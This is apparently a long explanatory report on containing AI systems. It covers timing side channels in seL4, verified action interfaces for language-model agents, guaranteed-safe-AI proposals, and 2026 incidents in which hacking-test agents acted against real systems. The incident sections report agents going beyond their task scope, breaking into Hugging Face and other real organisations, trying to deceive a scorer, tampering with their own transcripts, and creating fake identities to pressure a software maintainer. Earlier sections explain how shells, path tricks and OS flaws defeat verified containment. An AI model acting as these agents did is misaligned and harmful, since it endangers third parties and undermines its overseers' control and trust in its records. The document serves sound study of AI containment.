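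A theorem covers only the events that its model can express. Murray and colleagues give the example of a different kind of leak, which could occur if engineers moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers (small storage slots) and forgot to clear them when switching between programs. One program could then leave data there for another to read. The proof might still succeed, because those registers appear in neither the model nor the kernel's code. The mistake would violate the assumption that the model matches the hardware, and somebody has to check that assumption separately.

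Murray and colleagues openly excluded timing channels and named some they knew about, including shared caches. They argued that nobody could fully close these channels on ordinary hardware, so the best option was to limit their capacity according to the risk.

That gap looked more serious after 2018, when researchers published Spectre, a class of processor flaws. To save time, a processor guesses what a program will do next and starts on it early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the extra work can still affect how long later operations take. Buckley and colleagues explain that Spectre could make pieces of otherwise harmless code leak secrets through timing. A timing channel could therefore be dangerous even if the program holding the secret was not written to leak it.

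The damage a slow channel can do depends on what it carries. At 100 bits a second, it can carry 10 kilobytes, or several pages of text, in 800 seconds.

| Data | At 1 bit a second | At 100 bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key of 256 bits | 4.3 minutes | 2.6 seconds |
| Text of 10 kilobytes | 22 hours | 800 seconds |
| File of 1 gigabyte | 254 years | 2.5 years |

Lampson's easier option of limiting capacity can therefore protect a very large file but does little to protect a key. Even with a limit of one bit a second, the whole key could leak in less than five minutes.

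### Time protection

Operating systems already stop programs from reading one another's memory. Ge (2018), in *Time Protection*, argues that they should also stop programs from influencing one another's timing, and describes a version of seL4 that tries to do so. It uses three methods:

- **Partitioning:** Each program gets its own part of the larger caches.
- **Clearing:** The kernel resets the smaller caches and other shared parts of the processor before another program runs.
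- **Padding:** The kernel waits until a fixed time before starting the next program.

Padding is necessary because the weather program could otherwise learn something about the payroll program from how long clearing takes. If clearing takes between 20 and 50 microseconds, depending on what the payroll program did, the kernel always waits the full 50 microseconds.

Tests on x86 and Arm processors showed that these methods were largely effective, but the processors had no instruction for resetting some of their internal state, so no operating system could close the remaining channels. Researchers later added a suitable instruction to an open-source processor based on the RISC-V design. The instruction clears the state inside the processor core and then waits until a set time. Adding it increased the silicon area by only 0.4%.

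Buckley and colleagues tested their own version of seL4 on this processor. When two programs shared one copy of the kernel, they measured a channel of 0.0096 bits per observation. At 10,000 observations a second, this would amount to 96 bits a second. When each program had its own copy, the measurement fell to 0.0001 bits, which they couldn't distinguish from sampling error.

Measurements cover only the channels that somebody thought to test, so the team also wanted a proof. This is difficult because manufacturers don't publish exactly how a processor orders its memory accesses or decides what to keep in its caches. Buckley and colleagues avoid needing these details by recording every address that the kernel might touch. If the kernel reads one entry in a table, the record might include the entire table. As long as every recorded address belongs to the current program's partition, the exact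 order of access doesn't affect other programs.

Under their theorem, a system has time protection if its kernel has a security proof that includes this record and the kernel and hardware meet a list of requirements. The theorem covers a single processor core running completely isolated programs. It excludes physical channels such as heat, sound and electromagnetic radiation, so it wouldn't cover the kind of radio signal that reached Layzell's evolved circuits.

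Work on the proof exposed a mistake in the earlier design before the proof was complete. That design tried to put some shared kernel data into a known cache state by reading all of it at every switch. Buckley and colleagues found that this doesn't work reliably unless engineers know the cache's exact rule for discarding data.

### The state of the proof in 2026

Applying the theorem to seL4 has been harder than the team expected. Sison (2026) reports in *Where are we with Time Protection?* that, under the original plan, the record of touched addresses changed whenever the kernel accessed memory, which broke many existing proofs that relied on certain operations changing nothing. After the team had repaired some of these proofs, more than 685 breakages remained, plus an unknown number at lower levels.

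The team now uses a fixed set of permitted addresses for each program and aims to prove that the kernel never follows a reference outside that set. Two student theses from 2025 contributed to this approach. Nair's *Updating L4v invariants to aid time protection proofs* covers the abstract specification, and Liang's *Refining seL4's accounting of touched addresses for time protection* examines how to extend the result to the C code. In September 2026, the proof for the abstract specification was still in progress, so no one had yet proved time protection for the C code.

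Padding requires further work because the kernel has to know the longest a switch can take. If the fixed wait is 50 microseconds but clearing occasionally takes 60, the delay becomes a channel again. Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, report that they are still establishing reliable limits on how many times the kernel's loops repeat and how long each instruction takes.

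Complete isolation is also too strict for many uses. Suppose the weather program may send forecasts to the payroll program but must receive nothing back. If they share memory, the payroll program changes the cache just by reading a forecast, and the weather program can detect the change. Sison describes a solution in which the kernel copies the forecast into separate memory when it switches between the programs. Measurements suggest this works, but it has not yet been proved.

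### Keeping information out of a computation

Time protection is meant to stop information from getting out of a program. David "davidad" Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Side-channels* that it is much easier to stop information from getting in. He thinks that with the right precautions, developers could prevent an AI built for one task from learning any particular facts about human psychology or virology.

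He starts from the mathematical function. If a computer correctly calculates f(x), the answer is the same in Sydney and Zurich, no matter who is standing beside the machine. Code that only calculates f therefore can't get any information about its surroundings beyond what can be inferred from x.

An observer outside the computer has many more options. They can time the calculation, listen to the machine, or measure its heat and magnetic field. The answer can also influence people who read it in ways that are hard to notice. Designers can keep information out just by controlling what they feed into the program, but to keep it in, they have to anticipate every instrument an observer might use.

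Dalrymple's argument depends on two precautions. The program must run deterministically on error-correcting memory, without a clock, network access or a source of randomness. Its inputs must also reveal nothing specific about our world. He suggests choosing inputs that would be equally likely in a universe with different physics, where octopus-like minds built the AI. A system that learns Go by playing against itself meets this test, unlike one that learns from web pages or videos.

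If this works, it removes one source of unintended instrumental actions. An agent that had never received information about people would have no basis for planning a message like the puzzle-solving agent's, although its answers could still affect whoever read them.

### Objections to the asymmetry

Commenters on the essay doubted that real computers behave like mathematical functions. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. When a program adds a long list of numbers on several processors, the rounding errors might therefore show it how the machine divided the work. Dalrymple replied that much of computer arithmetic is natural enough for other civilisations to have invented it too. His critic answered that every design choice still reveals a few bits of information.

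The critic is probably right that the program could learn something about its computer. Ten bits would be enough to identify one of 1,024 equally likely designs. Learning virology would take far more information, but knowing the design might help the program find a flaw in the software that confines it.

Another commenter pointed out that Spectre had let confined programs read information from their surroundings. Dalrymple said this depended on access to timers or other unpredictable functions, which his sandbox would remove. The commenter suspected that a program might build a crude clock out of some hardware fault, and complained that the argument was close to circular. Preventing all unpredictable behaviour keeps outside information out, but it is unclear whether engineers can prevent all of it.

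In a 1975 reply to Lampson, Steven Lipner considered giving each program a virtual time that depended only on its own activity. According to Purdue University lecture notes that summarise the reply, it is unclear whether this could work, because users also have a sense of time from outside the system. A program that interacts with no one while it runs avoids that problem.

Random memory errors are a weaker objection. Dalrymple cites a rate of 0.2 to 20 faults per billion hours of device use and estimates that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took 1 to 3 million device-hours. This implies between 0.0002 and 0.06 faults in the run. A run 100 times longer might have as many as six, but a randomly flipped bit carries almost no information about the world. Faults that depend on temperature or on the program's own behaviour would be more worrying, since they aren't purely random.

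Large AI systems also run on thousands of processors at once, and small differences in timing can change the order of their calculations. Dalrymple thinks developers could make such systems deterministic with no noticeable loss of speed, and points out that programs on blockchains already have to run deterministically. He concedes that AI laboratories won't do this by default, and that no engineering is free of faults.

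For current AI agents, the restriction on inputs is a bigger obstacle than the hardware. A language model learns about people, computers and biology from its training text, so a sandbox added after training cannot keep those facts out. If the model then works as an agent with web access, it can learn more from every page it opens.

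## A verified action interface for language-model agents

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) treats a language model as a source of arbitrary requests and proves a property of the software that carries them out. The safeguard it proposes therefore doesn't depend on the model's knowledge or goals.

A language model only produces text, so it needs software, which developers call an agentic framework, to carry out its actions. If the model outputs a request to read a file, the framework interprets the request, opens the file and passes the contents back. Nobody can yet prove that a trained model will behave well, but the framework is ordinary code, and programmers know how to prove properties of ordinary code.

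### From a request to an effect

The framework first turns the model's text into a typed action, a record that must take one of a few fixed forms, such as a request to read the file at a given path. The possible typed actions make up the agent's action set. The framework then produces a boundary event, which is what it does to the outside world, such as opening the file. If the framework refuses the action, the event has no effect.

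A policy determines which events are acceptable. Formally, it is a condition that every step must meet:

Π(s, a, e, s′)

Here, s is the framework's state before the step, a is the typed action, e is the boundary event, and s′ is the state after it. The state can include a record of earlier events, so a policy can limit the number of steps or forbid outside messages once the agent has read a private file.

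Moon and Varshney write the framework in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They represent the language model as a procedure with no code inside, so Dafny must allow for it returning any typed action, an approach that verification researchers call "havoc". A successful proof therefore covers both a model that makes random requests and one that is planning an escape, provided that both act through the same interface.

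### Two machines and a theorem

The proof compares two descriptions of the framework. The abstract machine is a simple model of safe behaviour at the boundary. The concrete machine describes how the framework actually processes actions, including details such as its history. Safety is easier to prove for the abstract machine, and a relation called refinement carries the result over to the concrete one. Refinement has three requirements:

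1. The machines start in matching states.
2. Whenever the concrete machine takes a step, the abstract machine can take one with the same action and a matching event, and they end in matching states again.
3. If the abstract step obeys the abstract policy, the matching concrete step obeys the concrete policy.

By the soundness theorem, if the abstract machine obeys its policy for every possible sequence of actions and the concrete machine refines the abstract one, then the concrete machine obeys its policy at every step, whatever chooses the actions.

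Every run of the concrete machine has a matching abstract run with the same actions, because the machines start in matching states and, by the second requirement, each concrete step has a matching abstract step. The abstract run is safe because the abstract machine is safe for all sequences, so by the third requirement the concrete run is safe too.

Although the theorem lists these two conditions as assumptions, Dafny checks both for each framework. It can't check one other assumption, that the concrete machine accounts for everything the real computer does on the agent's behalf.

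### Reading a file in PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines of code. PocketFlow represents a workflow as a graph, and after each step it follows the connection whose label matches the latest action. Their version has four kinds of action and three rules. The agent may read files only inside a workspace folder, call only listed tools, and take a limited number of steps.

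Suppose the workspace is the folder /work and the model outputs a request to read /work/puzzle.txt. The concrete machine verifies that the path starts with /work and that the agent has steps left. It then produces a read event and adds the path to its record. The abstract machine can take a matching step, after which every recorded path still starts with /work.

Suppose the model outputs a request to open /home/anna/keys.txt. This is a valid typed action, so the model can request it, but the concrete machine produces only an event with no effect, so the file stays closed and the record of paths doesn't change. A persuasive explanation of why the agent needs the file makes no difference, because the check uses only the path.

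The read rule is rather weak, because the published theorem requires only that each recorded path start with the name of the workspace. If paths are plain text, /work/../home/anna/keys.txt passes, even though most operating systems interpret the two dots as the parent folder and so follow the path to Anna's file. Other code could resolve such paths before the check, but then the guarantee would also depend on that code.

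Proofs like this usually take experts a lot of work, so Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications and proofs. They ran the process four times on two workflows, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through a workflow. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

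These results show the method is practical for a very small framework. Moon and Varshney say a wider interface would need more proof cases, and that the next test is a framework with dozens of kinds of action.

### Asking for the computer

Suppose the agent trying to get a faster computer runs in this framework and has a permitted tool for sending messages. When it messages the person who hands out computers, the framework records a permitted tool call. The agent may well get its computer without breaking any rule, and the proof is still correct.

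A tight enough limit on steps would remove the incentive. With four steps, writing first is worth 2.1 expected solutions and starting work at once is worth 2.0. With three, the agent does better by starting work at once, but it has little time to solve puzzles. Even then, the limit removes the incentive only if the agent doesn't care about puzzles solved after its run ends.

A policy can refer to the details of an action, so a designer could instead restrict who receives messages. The agent might then write to a permitted colleague, who passes the request on. A rule against requests for computers in any wording would depend on what the agent's words mean, and Moon and Varshney exclude such rules. For the same reason, their method doesn't cover deception or manipulation.

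A policy can also forbid a sequence of events that somebody has identified as dangerous, such as reading a private file and then sending a message. But it can't account for the purpose of a sequence. The framework treats reading a staff directory and then writing to someone in it the same way whether the agent does this to get help with a puzzle or to get a new computer.

The method is better suited to harms that consist of a particular event. Moon and Varshney's examples include irreversible payments, deleted files and tampering with monitoring systems. If no typed action can make a payment, the agent can't make one through the framework, though it could still persuade a person to make one.

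### Effects that bypass the interface

The theorem describes the concrete machine, not the computer that runs the framework. To connect the two, Moon and Varshney assume effect exclusivity, meaning that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the verified interface and appears in the model as a boundary event.

A bug in the operating system could break this assumption. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that lets a program gain privileges it shouldn't have. Researchers disclosed it in April 2026, after it had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade. An agent that exploited such a flaw might no longer need the framework to affect the outside world. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox, though agents left their test environments several times in 2026.

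They also argue that the guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable, because it concerns the framework's code. This is true of the theorem but not of effect exclusivity, because a flaw like Copy Fail may exist for years before anyone exploits it, and a more capable agent is more likely to find it. Confidence in the whole system therefore still depends on the model's capabilities.

The trusted base also includes the policy, the definitions that match the two machines, Dafny and a small piece of code that delivers the typed actions. Dafny's compiler translates the verified code into Python, and nobody has proved that the Python behaves exactly like the concrete machine. Moon and Varshney tested the Python code with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. Their proof, like seL4's, doesn't cover timing.

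### A rule that applies to nothing

A proof checker can't tell whether a specification expresses what its writer wanted. Moon and Varshney therefore put each specification through three tests before the final proof:

- Dafny must be able to parse it and check its types.
- The proof must fail if they strip out most of the conditions that it relies on from one step to the next.
- The proof must also fail after a language model inserts a plausible mistake.

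Moon and Varshney normally didn't show the framework's code to the model that wrote the safety property, because it might have simply described what the code already did. For comparison, they also showed a model the code, which led to an unexpected failure in the document-lookup workflow.

That workflow keeps a record of the documents it has read and a list of those it may read. The standard specification template covered only tool calls and permitted tools. The model without access to the code used the tool-call record in place of the document record, so the rule still restricted which documents the agent could read. The model with access to the code identified the mismatch and left the tool-call record empty.

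In that second version, the record never contained any tool calls, so the rule "every recorded tool call is on the list" would be true no matter which tools the agent called. Both specifications passed all three tests, and Dafny accepted both proofs.

Moon and Varshney suggest a further test to confirm that each rule applies to something that can happen. This would detect rules that can never apply, but it would not show that a rule is missing. Every rule in the specification could pass even if nobody had thought to write one about messages.

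### The shell and the cost of removing it

Many coding agents have access to a shell, a program that runs whatever command it receives. If PocketFlow's list of tools includes the shell, the agent can run "cat /home/anna/keys.txt", which prints the private file. The framework records a permitted tool call but no read event, so the workspace rule never applies. Moon and Varshney warn that a general-purpose shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", meaning the proof guarantees little beyond the agent's use of the shell.

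A policy that inspected each command before it ran and allowed only provably harmless ones would block much of the work that people want a coding agent to do, because a single command can contain an entire program.

Designers can replace the shell with narrower tools, such as one that edits files and one that runs a project's tests. But combined, these tools can still do what a shell does. If the agent can edit the tests and then run them, it can run any program by putting it in a test file. The designer has to either stop the agent from editing the tests, which makes the agent less useful, or isolate the test runner, which means relying on a sandbox again.

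In their runs, Moon and Varshney tested whether the proofs would succeed, but not how much useful work an agent could do under the rules. Experiments with other ways of restricting agents give a better idea of how much useful work restrictions prevent.

### CaMeL, AgentSpec and VeriGuard

CaMeL, AgentSpec and VeriGuard all check an agent's actions as it works. CaMeL decides whether to allow a tool call based on where the data in it came from. This helps against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. AgentSpec applies rules that people or language models have written, such as a rule that the agent must ask the user before transferring money to anyone outside the family. VeriGuard proves that a piece of policy code satisfies a formal contract, then uses the code to check each action. Moon and Varshney's proof instead covers the framework that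 carries out the actions.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) illustrates why the origin of data matters. A sandbox that permits email can't stop an agent from following an injected instruction to send sensitive data in a plausible message, but CaMeL can block the message based on where the data came from. However, CaMeL's plans are written in a subset of Python, which is too flexible to allow strong guarantees about where information flows.

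AgentSpec's rules can be effective, although they don't prove anything about the agent. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) report that the rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe code executions. With a simulated household robot, they prevented every hazardous task in ten categories, such as pouring water on a laptop. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, so it failed about one in 13 of the safe tasks it would otherwise have completed.

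*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to write the policy code and another to extract the details of each action from the agent's text. The proof covers only the code, not the extraction. In an example from the paper's instructions to the model, the text gives an email address for Alex but only a name for Dona, and the expected output includes an invented address for her. A verified rule about outside addresses would then check the invented address instead of her real one.

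VeriGuard reduced the success rate of attacks to zero on one benchmark, but so did asking a language model whether each action followed the policy. The test therefore doesn't show that VeriGuard's proof made the agents more secure. But agents completed 63.3% of their tasks with VeriGuard and 40.2% with the language-model check when both methods used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

How a system responds to a violation also affects its usefulness. When VeriGuard responded by ending the task, agents completed no tasks. When it blocked only the offending action, they completed 38.1%. Asking the agent to make a new plan raised this to 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded. The best results came from asking for a new plan and blocking any tool call that broke the policy.

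### Proving what happens in the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) calls for guarantees about an AI system's effects as well as its outputs. The approach combines a world model, which predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

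In the puzzle example, the world model would include the person who hands out computers. People are hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a set of possible reactions and requiring the system to be safe under each. One possible reaction to the agent's message is to give the agent a computer. If the specification forbids the agent from obtaining one, the verifier would reject the message, even though the messaging tool is on the list of allowed tools.

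This improves on checking the names of tools, but a verifier that considered every conceivable reaction would reject nearly all messages, because someone might respond to almost any message by offering the agent a computer. If the designer includes fewer reactions, the agent can do more, but those reactions may not include what the person actually does.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes the broader objection that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, it would be very hard to collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the biological knowledge that some proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

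Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a ten-step guarantee holds with at least 99% probability. For 1,000 steps, this falls to about 37%. They add that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker only needs to predict the world well enough for one plan to work, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. The AI's understanding of the world might also be in a form that nobody can check.

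The doubts about biology matter little for containment verification, which makes no claims about what happens after a boundary event, but much more for a proof that an AI-designed drug won't harm anyone. *Formal Verification is Overrated* also supports using AI to build verified software, but not as a substitute for AI safety research or for generally capable AI, because a restricted alternative would be uncompetitive.

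Supporters can also point to small successes. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated method that extracted a Python program from a neural network trained to add numbers. Researchers then used Dafny to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. The talk calls this a toy example, but also proposes banning artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, similar to the ban on selling drugs without them.

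### Cheaper proofs in late 2026

Dalrymple launched the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, a page on ARIA's website, that the programme's original aim, set out in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in business- and safety-critical fields. The programme now concentrates on mathematical tools and their use in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. The page presents the change as a response to rapid progress in frontier AI. The new focus is on software, where even the sceptics welcome formal verification.

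Proofs about software have become much easier to produce. In late 2026, Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify the encryption code in the messaging app Signal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the agents wrote 5.3 million lines of proof about the instructions that the processor runs, and more than a million about the mathematics behind the protocol. They flagged 1% of the code for people to review.

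The project took four weeks, whereas seL4's first proof took about 20 person-years. The two aren't directly comparable because they cover different kinds of software and DeepMind could build on earlier work by the Signal Foundation. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the proof doesn't cover the whole app and that the method needs further development before it can handle very large codebases.

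If this progress continues, the work of writing proofs may soon stop limiting containment verification to tiny frameworks. Specifications will still be difficult to write, and a faster prover would also have accepted PocketFlow's empty rule. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that somebody must first define how an application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

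## Agents that left their test environments in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each reported that AI agents they were testing had acted against real computer systems. All the tests measured hacking ability. An agent typically had to break into a practice target and retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data that proved it had got in. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that they could measure the models' full ability.

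### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent is told to obtain a flag by exploiting one specified flaw in a program and no other. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, intended to keep it off the internet and separate from the other agents. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared package service inside the company.

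OpenAI described what happened next in a technical report in August 2026. It had also given access to its records to two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another.

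On 8 July, agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another through the package service. One agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used this unofficial message board.

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but an agent stuck on a hard task has much the same reason to look for another way to score.

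Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. Any agent could have got full marks by submitting the calculated flag, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check the transcripts to see how flags were obtained. But the agents had inferred from the benchmark's published paper that their transcripts would be read and a flag obtained in the wrong way would be rejected, so hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive the scorer.

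This false belief led the agents to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine-learning models and datasets. They hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, with clues about the scorer. On 10 July, one agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. The next morning, it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. About 700 took part in all. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

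Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. By then, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been broken into. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research systems, which agents had attacked separately. While investigating, staff found credentials that matched ones Hugging Face knew an intruder had taken. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the connection on 21 July. It had taken OpenAI a week to learn of its agents' role.

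### What the agents were trying to achieve

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI gave much the same explanation in its August report. Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, though an agent could have several reasons.

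| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The tools classed the scorer as the main reason for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. These categories overlap, since a record of another run could contain both a solution and clues about the scorer. The counts are also rough, because the tools ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail. But the investigators' conclusion fits the circumstances better than OpenAI's. The agents could already calculate the flag, and many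 were confident that their task had no legitimate solution, so they had little use for a stolen answer.

On either explanation, the attack was an unintended instrumental action. Breaking into Hugging Face earned no points, but the agents expected it to help them score later. The attack also shows that a mistake in an agent's environment model can make its behaviour worse. An agent with an accurate model of the scorer would still have cheated, but it would have submitted the calculated flag and stopped.

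One agent's reasoning looks much like the calculation in Hibbard's equations. The agent had prepared to tamper with the scoring process at the end of its run. It dropped the plan because it was more than 90% confident in the calculated flag, and estimated that tampering would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its submission in more than 20%.

Other actions are harder to explain this way. Some experiments required an agent to risk its own task, for instance by taking down its target program to see whether a modified version would replace it. One coordinating agent told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Many volunteers had little to lose, because they had already seen the calculated flag and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. But one gave up a very large remaining budget after others urged it to, and some described their help as altruistic.

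Omohundro and Bostrom expected capable agents to protect their own existence, but these agents ended their own runs. This is compatible with Hibbard's view that an agent values survival only as far as it raises the agent's score. But an agent's own score can't explain why it would help unfamiliar agents with theirs. Training is a more likely explanation. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool, and OpenAI thinks this habit carried over to improvised channels. Hibbard's objection to the word "drives" applies less well here, because a trained network has no explicit utility function and can pick up habits that its task doesn't justify.

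### Agents that knew the rules

Wijk and colleagues found no agent that decided hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. Many agents described it as out of scope, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but very few stopped. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

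One exception was an agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another agent vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering, although it had probably taken part in the attack. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human.

Some of the agents in July raised moral objections, as GPT-4o did in Thorstad's chat about curing cancer, but most of them carried on. Their attack did not come close to threatening humanity, so it doesn't refute Thorstad's main conclusion. It does suggest that a model's moral statements are weak evidence of what it will do over a long task with real tools.

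The agents also tried to falsify their own records. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain a command that differs from the one the agent ran. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the altered results in the transcripts it gave the investigators.

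The investigation had other limits. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to the list of questions, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators also had no access to the research model, so they couldn't test their account of its motives by rerunning it with different instructions. That account relies on the reasoning the agents wrote, which may be fairly candid about the cheating, since the agents seemed not to expect the scorer to read it.

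### Training that rewarded unintended routes

OpenAI searched the research model's training records for earlier signs of the same behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social network with a specific update time, but the site had no function for setting it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and also received a reward.

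Rewards like these make a model more likely to try similar things again. OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. Selection produced Layzell's radio circuits in much the same way, but these agents could also plan and describe their plans in words. Under the short-sighted training that Farquhar and colleagues tested, the final reward wouldn't have reinforced the earlier probing unless an overseer had approved of it.

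OpenAI allowed some agents more reasoning than others, and those with more were more likely to end up on the message board. Similarly, a detour becomes worthwhile for the puzzle-solving agent when it is allowed more steps.

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. This is the closest thing to a controlled experiment in the three organisations' accounts, and it is good news for ordinary users. But it doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the software, and a low rate may not be enough when agents can share what they find. If 5% of 50,000 agents would otherwise misbehave, a hundredfold reduction still leaves 25, and in July a single agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds.

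### Real companies mistaken for a simulation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed the access until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

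These models could reach the internet without breaking out of anything, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the machines online. According to their instructions, they were in a simulation without internet access. The instructions also placed no limits on where to look for the flag.

In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the practice target, found the real company and attacked it, obtaining credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic generally concludes that the models continued because they assumed this, but its description of the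 other two runs doesn't make the model's reasoning clear.

Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist, so it published a malicious package under that name. To do this it needed an account, which required an email address, which it thought required a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number, but they all failed, and it eventually managed without one. The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into more of the company's infrastructure.

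Early in this run, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. When automated scanners installed the package, the model treated them as part of the exercise too.

In the third case, when an internal research model couldn't reach its practice target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the system had no connection to the exercise, concluded that the system was real and stopped.

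Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. This is reasonable for the third case, where the model stopped once it had better information, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which had the information and continued. Anthropic also says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed. The company suggests that newer models may respond better, but warns that three isolated incidents with different tasks are not enough to establish this.

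### AISI's test with open internet access

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, across seven models, in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten runs (8%), the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

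On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. The agents had not tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, so this wasn't an escape in the sense that OpenAI's case was.

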